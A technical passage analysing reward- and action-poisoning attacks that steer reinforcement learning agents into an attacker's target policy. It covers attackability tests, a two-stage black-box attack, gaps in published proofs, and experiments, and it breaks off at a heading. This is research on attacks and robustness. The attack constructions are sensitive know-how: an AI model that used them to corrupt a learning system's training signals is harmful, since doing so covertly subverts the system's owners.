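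The attacker reports 0.6 for both non-target actions, which lowers the best action's reward by 0.3 and raises the worst action's by 0.3. If the attacker only lowered the best action's reward to 0.6, the reports for the best, worst and target actions would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.72. No weights fit those numbers, because the target's reward would have to be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A guarantee for linear rewards therefore wouldn't apply.

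If the learner's apparent regret after 10,000 rounds is 30, it departs from the target policy in at most 250 rounds, and the attacker changes the rewards by at most 75 in total. The learner loses 0.18 in each of the remaining rounds, of which there are at least 9,750, so its true regret is at least 1,755.

If the target's features are instead (0.4, 0.4), its true reward is 0.48. The false weights must still sum to 1.2, so one of the other actions looks worth at least 0.6, and the target's best possible margin is −0.12.

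| Target's features | Target's reward | Lowest possible reward of its best rival | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.48 | 0.6 | −0.12 |

The third target's features are 0.8 times the average of the other actions' features, so for any weights, its reward is 0.8 times the average of their rewards. If that average is positive, at least one of the other actions has a higher reward. To make the target the best action, the attacker would have to push all the rewards below zero. With weights (−0.1, −0.1), the target's reward is −0.08 and the others' are −0.1, but the attacker then has to lower the target's reward by 0.56 in almost every round.

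The action with features (0, 1) protects the learner here, although it has the lowest reward and the learner should never choose it. Without this action, the attacker could use the weights (0, 1.2), which reduce the reported reward of the best action to 0 and leave the target's at 0.48. Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which removing one of three actions makes the attack possible. They conclude that the attacker can always succeed when every action has its own features, as in an ordinary bandit.

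### The convex program

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues combine these conditions into one test for linear MDPs. The attacker knows the features φ, the reward weights θₕ and the transition probabilities, and has a target policy π†. They choose false reward weights θ†ₕ for every step h so as to maximise ε, subject to three constraints:

1. Q†ₕ(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†ₕ(s, a) + ε for every other action a,
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ,
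3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d.

Q† is the Q-function under the false rewards. The first two constraints apply at every state s that the target policy visits at step h with positive probability, and the third applies at every step. If ε* denotes the largest possible ε, then the environment is attackable for this target policy exactly when ε* > 0 (Theorem 4.2).

The first constraint requires the target policy to outperform the alternatives by a margin of ε at every state it reaches. The obstacle described by Rangi and colleagues affects this constraint, because the values depend on the true transition probabilities, which the attacker can't change. The second constraint ensures that the attacker doesn't have to change any rewards when the learner follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false rewards. With finitely many states and actions, all the constraints are linear or convex quadratic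 in the unknown weights, so standard solvers can find ε*.

When episodes have one step, the program reduces to the criterion of Wang and colleagues, apart from the limit on the weights. In the three-action example, the weights (0.6, 0.6) have length 0.85, which is below the limit of √2 ≈ 1.41, so ε* is 0.12, 0 and −0.12 for the three targets.

The program does not constrain rewards in states that the target policy never visits. If every episode of the river starts on the near bank, a swimmer who always rests never reaches the far bank, so the attacker can falsify the reward there without changing any reward in episodes that follow the target policy. If some episodes start on the far bank, the second constraint fixes the reward there at 1.

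The third constraint decides the outcome. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report ε* = −0.1 for the example of Rangi and colleagues, which is the value if episodes can start in either state and reports must lie between 0 and 1. The length limit alone is weaker. With one feature for each of the four state-action pairs, it allows weights of length 2, so the attacker could report −1 for moving and the margin would be positive. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that their proof also works with a direct limit on the change to each reward. Anyone applying the test has to pick the limit that matches what the attacker can report.

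Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues compute Q† as if the learner returns to the target policy after a departure. Suppose the target policy in the river says to rest on the near bank but, pointlessly, to swim on the far bank. A swimmer who crosses and then swims again earns nothing on the far bank, so the program finds a margin of 0.2 without falsifying any reward. A real learner would cross and then rest. The attacker can avoid this error by computing Q† with the best possible actions after a departure, and the problem stays convex.

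With that reading, the argument from regret to departures proves that ε* > 0 is enough. The attacker reports φ · θ† whenever the learner departs from the target policy or is in a state the policy doesn't visit, and reports the true reward otherwise. The second constraint makes all reports consistent with the weights θ†. A no-regret learner departs in at most R/ε* episodes on average, and the false rewards are bounded, so the corruption grows more slowly than K.

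### Why a negative margin protects

For the other direction, it is enough to find one no-regret learner that no low-corruption attack can steer. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB and argue by contradiction. Suppose ε* < 0, but an attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than K makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing fraction of episodes.

1. The learner then visits every state on the target policy's path in at least a fixed fraction of the episodes.
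2. The corruption per visit goes to zero. Working backwards from the last step, the learner's estimates for the target actions approach their true values.
3. Whenever the learner follows the target policy, it must rate the target action at least as highly as every other action, with bonuses included. The target action's bonus has shrunk to almost nothing, and the others' bonuses are never negative.
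4. In the limit, the learner's own weights describe rewards that agree with the true ones along the target policy's path and make no other action better. They satisfy the program with ε ≥ 0, which contradicts ε* < 0.

In the three-action example with the target (0.4, 0.4), the learner's estimate for the target approaches 0.48. Its two weights sum to about 1.2, so it rates one of the other actions at 0.6 or more and chooses that one. Uncorrupted rewards for the target action also give the learner evidence about the other actions, and the attacker can't suppress this evidence without corrupting rewards in almost every round.

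The proof modifies LSVI-UCB by replacing its fixed regularisation parameter λ with λ = 4HS√(dk) in episode k, where S is the number of states. This keeps the weight vectors short enough to satisfy the third constraint. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that the modified learner's regret still grows more slowly than K, but the rate rises from √K to K^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is an increase from 1,000 to about 32,000 after a million episodes.

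This step appears to need repair. The proof requires weights of length at most 1/(2S), which is 0.5 in the example. But any weights that predict 0.48 for the features (0.4, 0.4) have length at least 0.85, and by the second step of the proof, the learner's predictions approach the true values. The conclusion about the example still holds, because it follows from the estimates without any limit on their length. For longer episodes, the proof needs another way to ensure that the weights satisfy the third constraint.

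### Which learners resist

In an attackable environment, an attacker can steer every no-regret learner with small total changes to the rewards. As Wang and colleagues point out about their own definition, an environment counts as intrinsically robust if at least one no-regret learner resists all such attacks, so others may still be easy to steer.

The environment's linear structure protects only a learner that uses it, as the target (0.4, 0.4) shows. A learner that ignores the features and runs ordinary UCB on the three actions is still a no-regret learner. The actions' rewards are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.48, and the last is the target's. The attacker reports 0.38 for the best action and leaves the other two alone, so the target appears best by 0.1. UCB then tries the other actions only about log K times, so the attack succeeds with at most about that many changed rewards.

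For one-step episodes, UCRL-VTR with estimated rewards does use it. Apart from the clipping, the algorithm is then the same as LinUCB, the ridge-regression version of UCB in Wang and colleagues' proof, so it rejects the target (0.4, 0.4) for the reason given above. If its designer instead gave each action a separate reward feature, an attacker could steer it as easily as UCB.

For longer episodes, the theorem doesn't show that UCRL-VTR resists attack, because the proof tracks the Q-estimates of a modified LSVI-UCB. We can still settle the question by hand in particular environments. Suppose that in the river environment, one episode in a hundred starts on the far bank, reported rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each combination of bank and action has its own reward feature. Now suppose an attack using little corruption made UCRL-VTR rest in almost every episode.

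The learner would then rest on the far bank in about 1% of episodes. The corruption per visit would go to zero, so its estimate of the reward there would approach 1. Its estimate of the reward for swimming can't fall below 0, because no reported reward is negative. False rewards don't invalidate its transition confidence set, so its optimistic prediction of the next value after a swim would be at least about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Resting instead would be worth about 0.4 once its bonuses had shrunk. The learner would therefore swim, so the attack can't have worked.

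### Ties

The case ε* = 0 is more delicate than the theorem suggests, because the detailed proof by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues covers only ε* < 0. For ε* = 0, they argue that a successful attack must make the target policy strictly best, which the program rules out.

The conclusion is right for the target (0.5, 0.5), and no amount of reward corruption can make LinUCB choose it. The target's features are halfway between those of the other two actions, so its estimated reward is always the average of theirs. By the triangle inequality, its bonus is smaller than the average of their bonuses. At least one of the other actions therefore has a higher optimistic value in every round, whatever rewards the attacker has reported.

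But the argument covers only attackers who leave the target's rewards unchanged. Suppose each action has its own features, the better action earns 0.8, the target earns 0, and reported rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The attacker can lower the better action's reported reward to 0 but no further, so the two actions tie and ε* = 0. The attacker can break the tie by also raising the target's reported reward by a small ε in every round.

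Raising the target's reward takes a total corruption of εK, and the learner departs from the target at most R/ε times. With ε = √(R/K), both quantities equal √(RK), which grows more slowly than K whenever R does. The environment is then attackable under the definition, even though ε* = 0. UCB departs only about (log K)/ε² times, and choosing ε to balance this against εK reduces the total corruption to order K^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Zeng and colleagues found the same power of K for fake records when the target's reward is at the floor.

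Wang and colleagues try to cover ε* = 0 with an argument about LinUCB. A learner that rarely tries the other actions keeps a larger bonus for them than for the target, which should lead it to choose another action when the estimates are nearly tied. Their proof assumes that the remaining effect of the corruption vanishes faster than this difference in bonuses, but a budget that grows more slowly than K doesn't guarantee that. If both the corruption and the number of departures grow like K^0.9, the corruption shifts the estimates by about K^−0.1, which shrinks more slowly than the bonuses, at about K^−0.45, ignoring logarithms.

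### Every state the target policy visits

The program requires the target policy to be optimal in every state it visits, however rarely. In the river example, when reported rewards must lie between 0 and 1, starting just one episode in a hundred, or even one in a million, on the far bank makes ε* negative.

An attacker can still overcome this with a small total change to the rewards. Suppose 1% of episodes start on the far bank and the attacker reports 0.367 instead of 1 for resting there at the second step. Swimming from the near bank is then worth 0.6 × 0.367 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.3, and resting is worth 0.1 more. The attacker changes the reward by 0.633 in each episode that starts on the far bank. Over 1,000 episodes these changes total about 6, in addition to the changes made when the learner swims, which totaled 48 in the original attack. Over a million episodes the far-bank changes total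 about 6,300, and they keep growing in proportion to K, so the environment counts as intrinsically robust. Because the definition concerns only how the total grows, a short attack on a robust environment may still require only small changes.

An attacker may also accept several actions in some states. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of target policies by requiring a margin only over the actions the attacker does not accept. All the policies in a set must visit the same states. Otherwise the learner might prefer an acceptable action that leads to a state where the attacker has no control, and the attack would fail even though the attacker could impose one of the policies on its own. If the policies visit different states, the attacker has to solve the program separately for each one.

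## Steering UCRL-VTR without knowing the environment

The convex program needs the true reward weights and transition probabilities. An attacker who doesn't know them has to learn about the environment by watching the learner while steering it with false rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose such an attack and analyse it against an optimistic model-based learner like UCRL-VTR. Under several assumptions, at least one of which generally fails, they prove that the total corruption is at most order K^(3/4), compared with order √K for an attacker who knows the environment.

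The attacker knows the features φ and the target policy π†. For each step h, they also have a set of states Cₕ, called the certified support, where they intend to make the target policy look best. They see every state, action, true reward and next state. Every reward they report must lie between 0 and 1.

In Stage 1, which lasts K₁ episodes, the attacker reports invented rewards that make the target policy look best, so the learner follows that policy and produces data about it. In Stage 2, the attacker reports nearly true rewards for the target actions and lowers the rewards for all other actions.

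### Choosing the values before the rewards

For each step, the attacker looks for weights w that score the target action's features above those of every other action:

ε₁ = max min [φ(s, π†(s)) · w − φ(s, a) · w],

with the maximum over ‖w‖ ≤ 1/(2S) and the minimum over states s in Cₕ and actions a ≠ π†(s). Here S is the number of states. This program contains no rewards or transition probabilities, so the attacker can solve it before the learner starts. Setting w = 0 gives a margin of zero, and if some step allows nothing better, the attacker gives up. Otherwise they set qₕ = Swₕ and try to make the learner's Q-values equal φ(s, a) · qₕ.

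The attacker then needs rewards that produce these Q-values. If the learner follows the target policy from the next step on, the next state s′ is worth v(s′) = φ(s′, π†(s′)) · qₕ₊₁. In a linear MDP the expectation of v(s′) is φ(s, a) · bₕ, where the vector bₕ depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The attacker estimates bₕ by ridge regression of the observed v(s′) on φ(s, a), and reports

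r̃ₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (qₕ − b̂ₕ).

Suppose the chosen weights make the near bank worth 0.1 and the far bank 0.4 at step 2 of the river. At step 1, they give resting a Q-value of 0.3 and swimming 0.1. The expected next value is 0.1 after resting and 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28 after swimming. The attacker learns the 0.28 from the learner's own swims. The attacker should therefore report 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 for resting and 0.1 − 0.28 = −0.18 for swimming.

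The attacker also uses value-targeted regression here. Because v is fixed throughout Stage 1, the errors average to zero, and the confidence radius is only of order √d.

The reported reward of −0.18 is out of range, because Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume that all Stage 1 rewards lie between 0 and 1. Their program doesn't enforce this range, but the attacker can usually bring the rewards into it by scaling them down and adding a constant. Adding 0.2 to both rewards in the example doesn't change which policy is best. The rewards also stay linear, because in their version of the linear MDP the features of each state and action sum to one.

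If every state-action pair has its own feature, the attacker has nothing to learn in Stage 1. In that case the best weights give every certified state the same value, so it doesn't matter where the actions lead. The attacker needs the regression only when actions share features.

After each episode, the attacker computes a lower bound on the margin. This bound is Sε₁ minus twice the sum of the widest confidence intervals for the next-step term. When it reaches a threshold of order 1/S, the attacker freezes the reward function. The learner then faces a fixed environment in which the target policy is best by at least that threshold.

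### Penalising every other action

The attacker calls an episode clean if it comes after the freeze and the learner followed the target policy throughout. The true rewards in these episodes are a representative sample of what the target policy earns. The attacker regresses the total remaining reward on φ(s, π†(s)) to get an estimate Q̂ of the target policy's Q-function.

For every other action, the attacker computes an upper bound on how much better than the target action it might be:

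g(s, a) = max{0, Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, π†(s))} + α × (the lengths of φ(s, a) and φ(s, π†(s)) added together).

α is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, and the lengths use the inverse of the regression's matrix, as in the exploration bonus. The attacker then looks for penalty weights uₕ, of length at most √d, with the largest ε that satisfies

φ(s, a) · uₕ ≥ g(s, a) + ε for every a ≠ π†(s), and φ(s, π†(s)) · uₕ = 0,

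at all certified states. If the largest value, ε₂, is positive, Stage 2 begins. For a non-target action the attacker reports the true reward minus φ(s, a) · uₕ, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. For a target action they report the true reward plus a correction meant to offset the false rewards of Stage 1.

### Where K^(3/4) comes from

The theorem assumes that ε₂ is of order 1/S. Every episode in which the learner departs from the target policy then adds at least ε₂ to its apparent regret, as it does with a fully informed attacker. If R₂ is the regret in Stage 2, the learner therefore departs in at most about S × R₂ episodes. The attacker changes at most H rewards in each of these episodes, by at most √d each, so the penalties total at most about H√d × S × R₂.

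For R₂, the theorem assumes the inequality

R₂ ≤ c d√(H³K) × (1 + N₁ + e√K),

where c is a constant, N₁ is the number of non-target actions the learner took in Stage 1, and e is the attacker's error in estimating the target policy's Q-values. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues take N₁ to be of order √K₁ and e to be of order 1/√K₁, leaving out other factors. Stage 1 and the later corrections each change the rewards by at most HK₁ in total. Together this gives

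C ≤ HK₁ + d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S × (√(KK₁) + K/√K₁), up to constants and logarithms.

A longer Stage 1 produces more departures but a better estimate. Setting K₁ = √K makes the two terms in brackets equal and minimises their sum. Each term is then K^(3/4), and HK₁ is only H√K, so the bound becomes d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S K^(3/4). If K is a million, Stage 1 lasts 1,000 episodes.

The bound is informative only when it is below HK, the largest possible total change to rewards between 0 and 1. This requires K to exceed d⁶H⁶S⁴, which is about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ episodes for d = H = 10 and S = 20.

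| Version of the bound | Total corruption | Episodes before it drops below HK |
|---|---|---|
| As published | d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S K^(3/4) | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limiting each change to 1 | d H^(5/2) S K^(3/4) | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Also restoring the factors in N₁ | d² H⁵ S² K^(3/4) | 2.6 × 10³⁴ |

The second row is an improvement with no drawback, because a clipped reward can't differ from the true one by more than 1. The third row restores factors that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues drop when they write only √K₁, although their final bound shows its dependence on d, H and S. The learner's regret after the freeze is of order d√(H³K₁) and the margin is 1/S, so the learner may depart from the target policy in dS√(H³K₁) episodes, and N₁ can be H times as large.

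The same count limits how short Stage 1 can be. The proof guarantees clean episodes only if K₁ exceeds d²H³S², which is 40 million in this example. The logarithmic regret bound of He and colleagues applies to the frozen environment and grows more slowly, but with its explicit constant it exceeds 8 × 10¹¹ here even without the logarithmic factors.

The theorem uses the regret rate that Ayoub and colleagues prove for transition weights that are the same at every step, but the attack lets the transitions vary by step. The extra factor of √H that Zhou and colleagues point out raises the published threshold another hundredfold. The rate also depends on the dimension of the linear mixture, which can be much larger than that of the linear MDP. With 20 states, 5 actions and a separate feature for each state-action pair, the linear mixture has dimension 2,000 and the linear MDP has dimension 100.

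### Old rewards in the learner's memory

Both stages require a regret bound for a learner that already has data. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state in Proposition C.2 that UCRL-VTR satisfies its usual bound from whenever the attacked environment becomes fixed. They argue in the proof that old data can only shrink the confidence set.

This is right for the transition model, because false rewards don't invalidate its confidence set. But it fails for a learner that estimates rewards from reports, because reports from before the change describe a different reward function.

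The earlier two-action example is a counterexample to the proposition. In that example, 20 false reports make the learner abandon the better action forever. Suppose the attacker leaves after the twentieth report. The rewards are then fixed and true, so the proposition would limit the learner's subsequent regret to order √K, but the learner loses 0.2 in every round.

The published UCRL-VTR, which is given the reward function, satisfies the proposition but is immune to the attack. A learner could satisfy the proposition and still be vulnerable only if it received the complete new reward function after every change.

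This affects Stage 1 first. Until the freeze, the reported reward function changes after every episode. Even if the freeze comes after √K₁ episodes, the old reports can differ from the frozen rewards by a total of H√K₁. A learner with a suitably widened confidence radius would have extra regret of about this amount times √K₁, which is of order K₁. Stage 1 has only K₁ episodes, so the learner could depart from the target policy in all of them without violating this bound. A learner with the standard radius has no guarantee. In practice the reports approach the frozen rewards as the attacker's estimates improve, so the damage may be smaller, but the proof doesn't show this.

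### The assumed regret inequality

For Stage 2, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues assume the inequality for R₂ rather than relying on Proposition C.2. They describe this inequality as already including the effect of the corrections on the learner.

The inequality is plausible in simple cases. Suppose episodes have one step, each action has its own feature, and the target's true reward is 0.1. In Stage 1 the attacker reports 0.25 for n trials of the better action. If the attacker reports 0 for that action in Stage 2, its average reported reward falls below 0.1 after 1.5n more trials. Ignoring the bonus, the extra departures are then proportional to N₁, without the factor √K in the assumed inequality. There is no such argument for shared features and longer episodes.

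The term with e is harder to justify. It measures an error in the attacker's estimate, which the learner never sees, and the penalty already includes a safety margin for that error. Without this term, the bound would give no reason for a long Stage 1, so the choice K₁ = √K depends on the assumption rather than on a proved property of the learner.

The inequality has no separate term for the false rewards on target actions, which the corrections are supposed to offset. For each step, the attacker sums the differences between reported and true rewards on target actions in Stage 1. The theorem assumes a schedule of corrections that keeps rewards in range and whose total size is at most these sums. Making no corrections satisfies this condition, so the condition doesn't ensure that the false rewards are offset.

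Sometimes no useful correction exists. If the target action truly earns 0 and Stage 1 reported 0.5, offsetting the difference would require negative rewards. The sums can also be zero when the learner's estimates are wrong, because an excess of 10 in one state cancels a shortfall of 10 in another.

### A support that includes every reachable state

The theorem requires that every episode start in the certified support and that no action lead out of it, so the support must include every state the learner could reach. An attacker who doesn't know the environment must either know this set in advance or certify all states.

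This condition also limits the attacker's options, because Stage 2 preserves the rewards of target actions throughout the certified support. In the river, swimming can reach the far bank, so the support must include the far bank and Stage 2 must leave the reward there at 1. The attacker therefore cannot make swimming unattractive by lowering that reward, whereas a fully informed attacker can when every episode starts on the near bank.

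The theorem also assumes that certification takes only about √K₁ episodes, which is K^(1/4) when K₁ = √K. With a million episodes, that is about 32, up to logarithmic factors. By then, the confidence intervals must be narrow for every certified state and action, including actions the rewards discourage. The theorem's "sufficient excitation" condition amounts to assuming that the learner tries everything often enough despite the rewards.

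### Why Stage 2 can't certify a margin

Stage 2 has a more basic problem, because the clean episodes contain only target actions. In the two-action example, the attacker learns nothing from them about the better action's reward, so it can't tell how large a penalty it needs.

When actions share features, target actions can provide some information about non-target actions. The features of a non-target action split into a combination of certified target features and a part of length ℓ perpendicular to those target features.

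1. The penalty weights are perpendicular to all target features, so only the second part contributes to the penalty, which is at most √d × ℓ.
2. The clean episodes contain no data on the second part. Its contribution to the confidence width therefore stays at αℓ/√λ, however long Stage 1 lasts.
3. A positive margin requires the penalty to exceed this width, so α/√λ must be less than √d.
4. The standard radius α is √λ times the known bound on the length of the weights, plus a positive term for noise. At the last step these are the reward weights, and the linear MDP's bound on their length is √d. So α/√λ is greater than √d.

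If ℓ is zero, the penalty is zero and the program fails as well. So unless the attacker knows a tighter bound on the weights, ε₂ is never positive, however many clean episodes the attacker collects. The theorem's assumption that ε₂ is of order 1/S then can't hold.

The attacker could avoid this problem by also using the true rewards they see for non-target actions during Stage 1, both before the freeze and whenever the learner later departs from the target policy. The published regression omits these observations. Including them would require a new argument about how many there are, since Stage 1 is designed to make them rare.

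An earlier attack on linear bandits by Wang and colleagues avoids the problem in another way. It also has two stages and begins by imitating an environment in which the target is best. The attacker uses the target's true rewards to estimate only the part of the reward weights that determines them, and chooses the rest freely. In the three-action example with the target (0.6, 0.6), the target's reward is 0.72, so the two weights must sum to 1.2, which is enough for the attacker to choose the false weights (0.6, 0.6). The attacker never needs the other actions' true rewards, because the attack replaces them instead of subtracting a penalty from them. For longer episodes, the attacker would still have to learn where the other actions lead.

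Wang and colleagues also point out that a learner with a change detector could notice the switch between stages. Such a learner could notice the attack on UCRL-VTR too, since it changes the rewards for both target and non-target actions at a single moment.

### Clipping

Suppose the attacker somehow knew the target policy's Q-values exactly. The program could then find a positive margin, but clipping could make it meaningless.

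When every episode in the river starts on the near bank, the attacker can penalize only swimming. With four separate features, the penalty weights can have length 2, and the program returns a margin of about 1.41. But swimming already earns 0, so the attacker still reports 0 after clipping. Swimming first remains the better choice, so the learner swims.

The proof of the Stage 2 margin doesn't account for this. It includes the claim that clipping only lowers the rewards of non-target actions, but clipping a negative number to 0 raises it. The same appendix later includes the correct claim that clipping shrinks the penalty. The attacker could avoid false certificates by adding a constraint that keeps the penalised rewards in range, but fewer environments would then be attackable.

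Clipping can also make the rewards nonlinear in the features. Suppose the target has features (1, 0) and two other actions have features (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). With reward weights (0.3, 0.4), their rewards are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35. The program maximises the margin, so it uses the longest penalty allowed, u = (0, 1.41). This makes the rewards of the two other actions negative, so the attacker clips both to 0 and leaves the target's at 0.3. If the reported rewards were linear, the third action's reward would be 0.15, because its features are the average of the first two actions' features.

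The attack would probably still work here, since the target looks clearly best. But a regret guarantee for linear rewards doesn't cover these reports, so it doesn't bound how often the learner departs from the target. With a separate feature for every state and action, any reward function is linear, so this problem doesn't arise.

### What a failed certificate means

The algorithm returns "non-attackable" whenever one of its tests fails. According to Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, this result means only that their construction failed with the available data and the chosen support. An attack might still succeed if it used another support or a richer class of false rewards, or if it changed over time.

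The three-action example with the target (0.6, 0.6) shows that the test can fail even with perfect information. In this example, a fully informed attacker achieves a margin of 0.12 by lowering the best action's reward and raising the worst action's by the same amount.

Stage 2 can't do this because it requires a penalty for both actions. The penalty weights must be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.6), so they have the form (y, −y), and penalizing one action gives the other an equal bonus. With exact Q-values, g is 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18 for the best action and 0 for the worst. The largest ε that satisfies both y ≥ 0.18 + ε and −y ≥ ε is ε₂ = −0.09.

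The cause is the maximum with zero in the definition of g. Without it, g would be −0.42 for the worst action, because that action is already 0.42 below the target. The constraints would then allow y = 0.3 and a margin of 0.12, the same as for the informed attacker. The attacker could drop the maximum, because the bound on how much better each action might be remains valid without it.

### Learning from a sequence of learners

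Stage 1 leaves old rewards in the target learner's data. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who faces L learners, one after another, in the same finite environment. Their attack, U2, explores with the first few learners and then attacks the rest. Each learner starts without data, so changing the rewards between phases doesn't interfere with the attack.

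During exploration, U2 replaces every reward with a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, whatever the learner does. All policies are then equally good, but the learner can't determine this without trying every action. If it rarely tried some action, its data would look almost the same whether that action was worse than the others or much better, so it would often choose wrongly in one of the two cases. A learner that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy therefore has to collect data on every state and action. The attacker can use this data too, and it is the kind that Stage 2 lacks.

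The attacker then builds a set of plausible environments and lowers the reward of each non-target action by

max{0, Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + ε/μ_low}.

Q_high is the highest plausible value of taking the action and then following the target policy, and V_low is the lowest plausible value of following the target policy from the start. The last term uses a lower bound on how often the learner visits the state if it deviates from the target policy only in that state. Rakhsha and colleagues want each wrong policy to be worse than the target policy by ε overall, so rarely visited states need larger penalties.

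The number of learners used for exploration grows only like log L, so the average cost of exploration per learner approaches zero as L increases. For the remaining learners, the largest penalty exceeds what a fully informed attacker would need by at most a chosen amount m. But the constants are large. For 20 states, 5 actions, 1,000 learners, a discount factor of 0.9 and m = 0.1, the analysis allows for at least 2 × 10¹⁰ observations of every state and action.

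U2 also requires every policy to visit every state with positive probability. The river violates this when all episodes start on the near bank. Finally, U2 doesn't limit reported rewards to a fixed range, so clipping can't weaken its penalties.

### Learning by replacing actions

An attacker who can change actions as well as rewards can do without this exploration. The combined attack by Rangi and colleagues needs no knowledge of the environment and requires total corruption of order √K, the best possible order. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) attacks by changing only actions, also in finite environments.

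The attacker leaves target actions alone. An attacker who knows the environment replaces every other action with the one that is worst if the learner follows the target policy afterwards, so every non-target action looks worse to the learner than the target action. If Δ is the smallest difference in value between the target action and the worst one, a learner with regret R departs from the target policy at most R/Δ times on average.

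LCB-H is the version for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the environment and must first find the worst actions. When the learner picks a non-target action, LCB-H substitutes the target action with probability 1 − 1/H. Otherwise it substitutes the non-target action with the smallest lower confidence bound, whereas an optimistic learner picks the action with the largest upper confidence bound.

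The attacker substitutes the target action often enough to estimate the target policy's values from the same episodes. For each such substitution, the estimate multiplies the observed later rewards by H/(H − 1) to correct for the times the attacker substituted another action. Even if the attacker substitutes the target action at every remaining step, the total weight stays below e ≈ 2.72, and for H = 10 it is at most 2.58. Using the worst action more often would strengthen the attack but make these estimates noisier.

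Liu and Lai's cost bound is of order HR/Δ plus SAH⁴ log(KH)/Δ², where A is the number of actions and the second term accounts for finding the worst actions. R is more demanding than ordinary regret here because LCB-H changes its substitute as it learns. The learner therefore faces a changing environment, and R compares it with the best policy for each separate episode. An ordinary regret guarantee doesn't bound R. For UCB-H, an optimistic version of Q-learning, Liu and Lai prove a logarithmic bound directly.

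LCB-H also can't impose a policy that is worst in some state. For example, it can't impose resting in the river, because there is no third action that could make swimming look worse than resting at the first step. A false reward on the far bank can impose resting.

Liu and Lai simulated LCB-H in an environment with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, for a billion episodes. The learners were UCB-H, a variant of UCB-H, and UCBVI, which learns a transition model by counting. Against all three, the number of changed actions grew logarithmically, and LCB-H did nearly as well as a fully informed attacker who also used the worst action with probability 1/H. The general bound is much looser. Even if Δ were 0.5 and it only had to hold with probability 80%, its second term would exceed the ten billion steps of the simulation.

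## Experiments on attacked optimistic learners

If a regret guarantee limits how often a learner departs from the target policy, the attacker's average cost should fall as the learner gains experience. Among the optimistic model-based learners on which this has been tested, UCRL is the most similar to UCRL-VTR, though it counts next states rather than predicting values as UCRL-VTR does.

### UCRL in a four-state chain

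In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) attacked UCRL in a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. An action works with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the learner to a random state. The reward depends only on the state and is −2.5 in the first, 0.5 in the next two and −0.5 in the last. The target policy always goes right. There are no episodes, and the learner maximises its average reward per step.

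The attacker knows the environment and, in each state, lowers the reward for going left until a learner that goes left only there loses at least 0.1 per step on average. Rakhsha and colleagues compared this attack with one that can change any reward and minimizes the total or largest change to the reward function. In 20 runs, the average cost of the first attack fell towards zero, while the total cost of the second, which also changed the rewards of target actions, grew in proportion to time.

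The order reverses when the victim plans from a given reward function instead of learning. The attacker then changes the function only once, and being able to alter the target's rewards can make the required change much smaller.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), an extended version, adds a nine-state environment, attacks that change rewards and transitions together, and a Q-learning victim with a constant exploration rate of 0.001. The share of non-target actions and the average cost kept falling against UCRL but levelled off against Q-learning. If Q-learning explores by choosing uniformly between two actions, it takes a non-target action about 500 times in every million steps, however well it has learned.

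The contrast fits Zuo's suggestion that optimistic learners are easy to exploit, but the comparison is confounded because UCRL maximised average reward and Q-learning maximised discounted reward. UCRL-VTR, which ignores transitions that don't affect reward, might take even less corruption to steer than UCRL, but these runs can't show that.

### Learned features for continuous tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their convex program on four larger tasks. The learner has to make a simulated legged robot run forwards in Half-Cheetah, drive a car up a hill in MountainCar, and balance a rod upright in Pendulum. FrozenLake is a grid of 64 squares with a gift in one corner.

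The program needs features that make the environment a linear MDP. To get them, they used CTRL, a method that Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*. CTRL trains neural networks for φ and μ so that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) p(s′),

where p is a fixed distribution over states. The networks see the real next state among random decoys and learn to give it a high score φ · μ. In the two-bank river, with p uniform, the correct scores for a swim are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the far bank and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the near bank. As the number of decoys grows, the fit approaches maximum likelihood, so CTRL tries to learn the whole next-state distribution.

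CTRL-UCB adds the usual ellipsoidal exploration bonus and caps it at 2. The bonus isn't linear in φ, so the practical version adds a small nonlinear term to its Q-function. Without an attack, a version with a two-layer Q-network scored about 4,900 on Half-Cheetah after 200,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for soft actor-critic, the deep-learning algorithm it builds on. Both scored about 168 on Pendulum. The learned features are good enough for choosing actions, but the scores don't prove that the tasks are linear in them.

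The experiments tested attacks on LSVI-UCB and CTRL-UCB but not on UCRL-VTR, the learner in the black-box theorem. LSVI-UCB has no transition model, and CTRL-UCB fits its model to next states, so the experiments don't show how false rewards affect a transition model through value targets.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues created target policies by training a learner on altered rewards. The cheetah learned to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill, and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees. They then restored the original rewards and attacked a new learner.

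### One task, two labels

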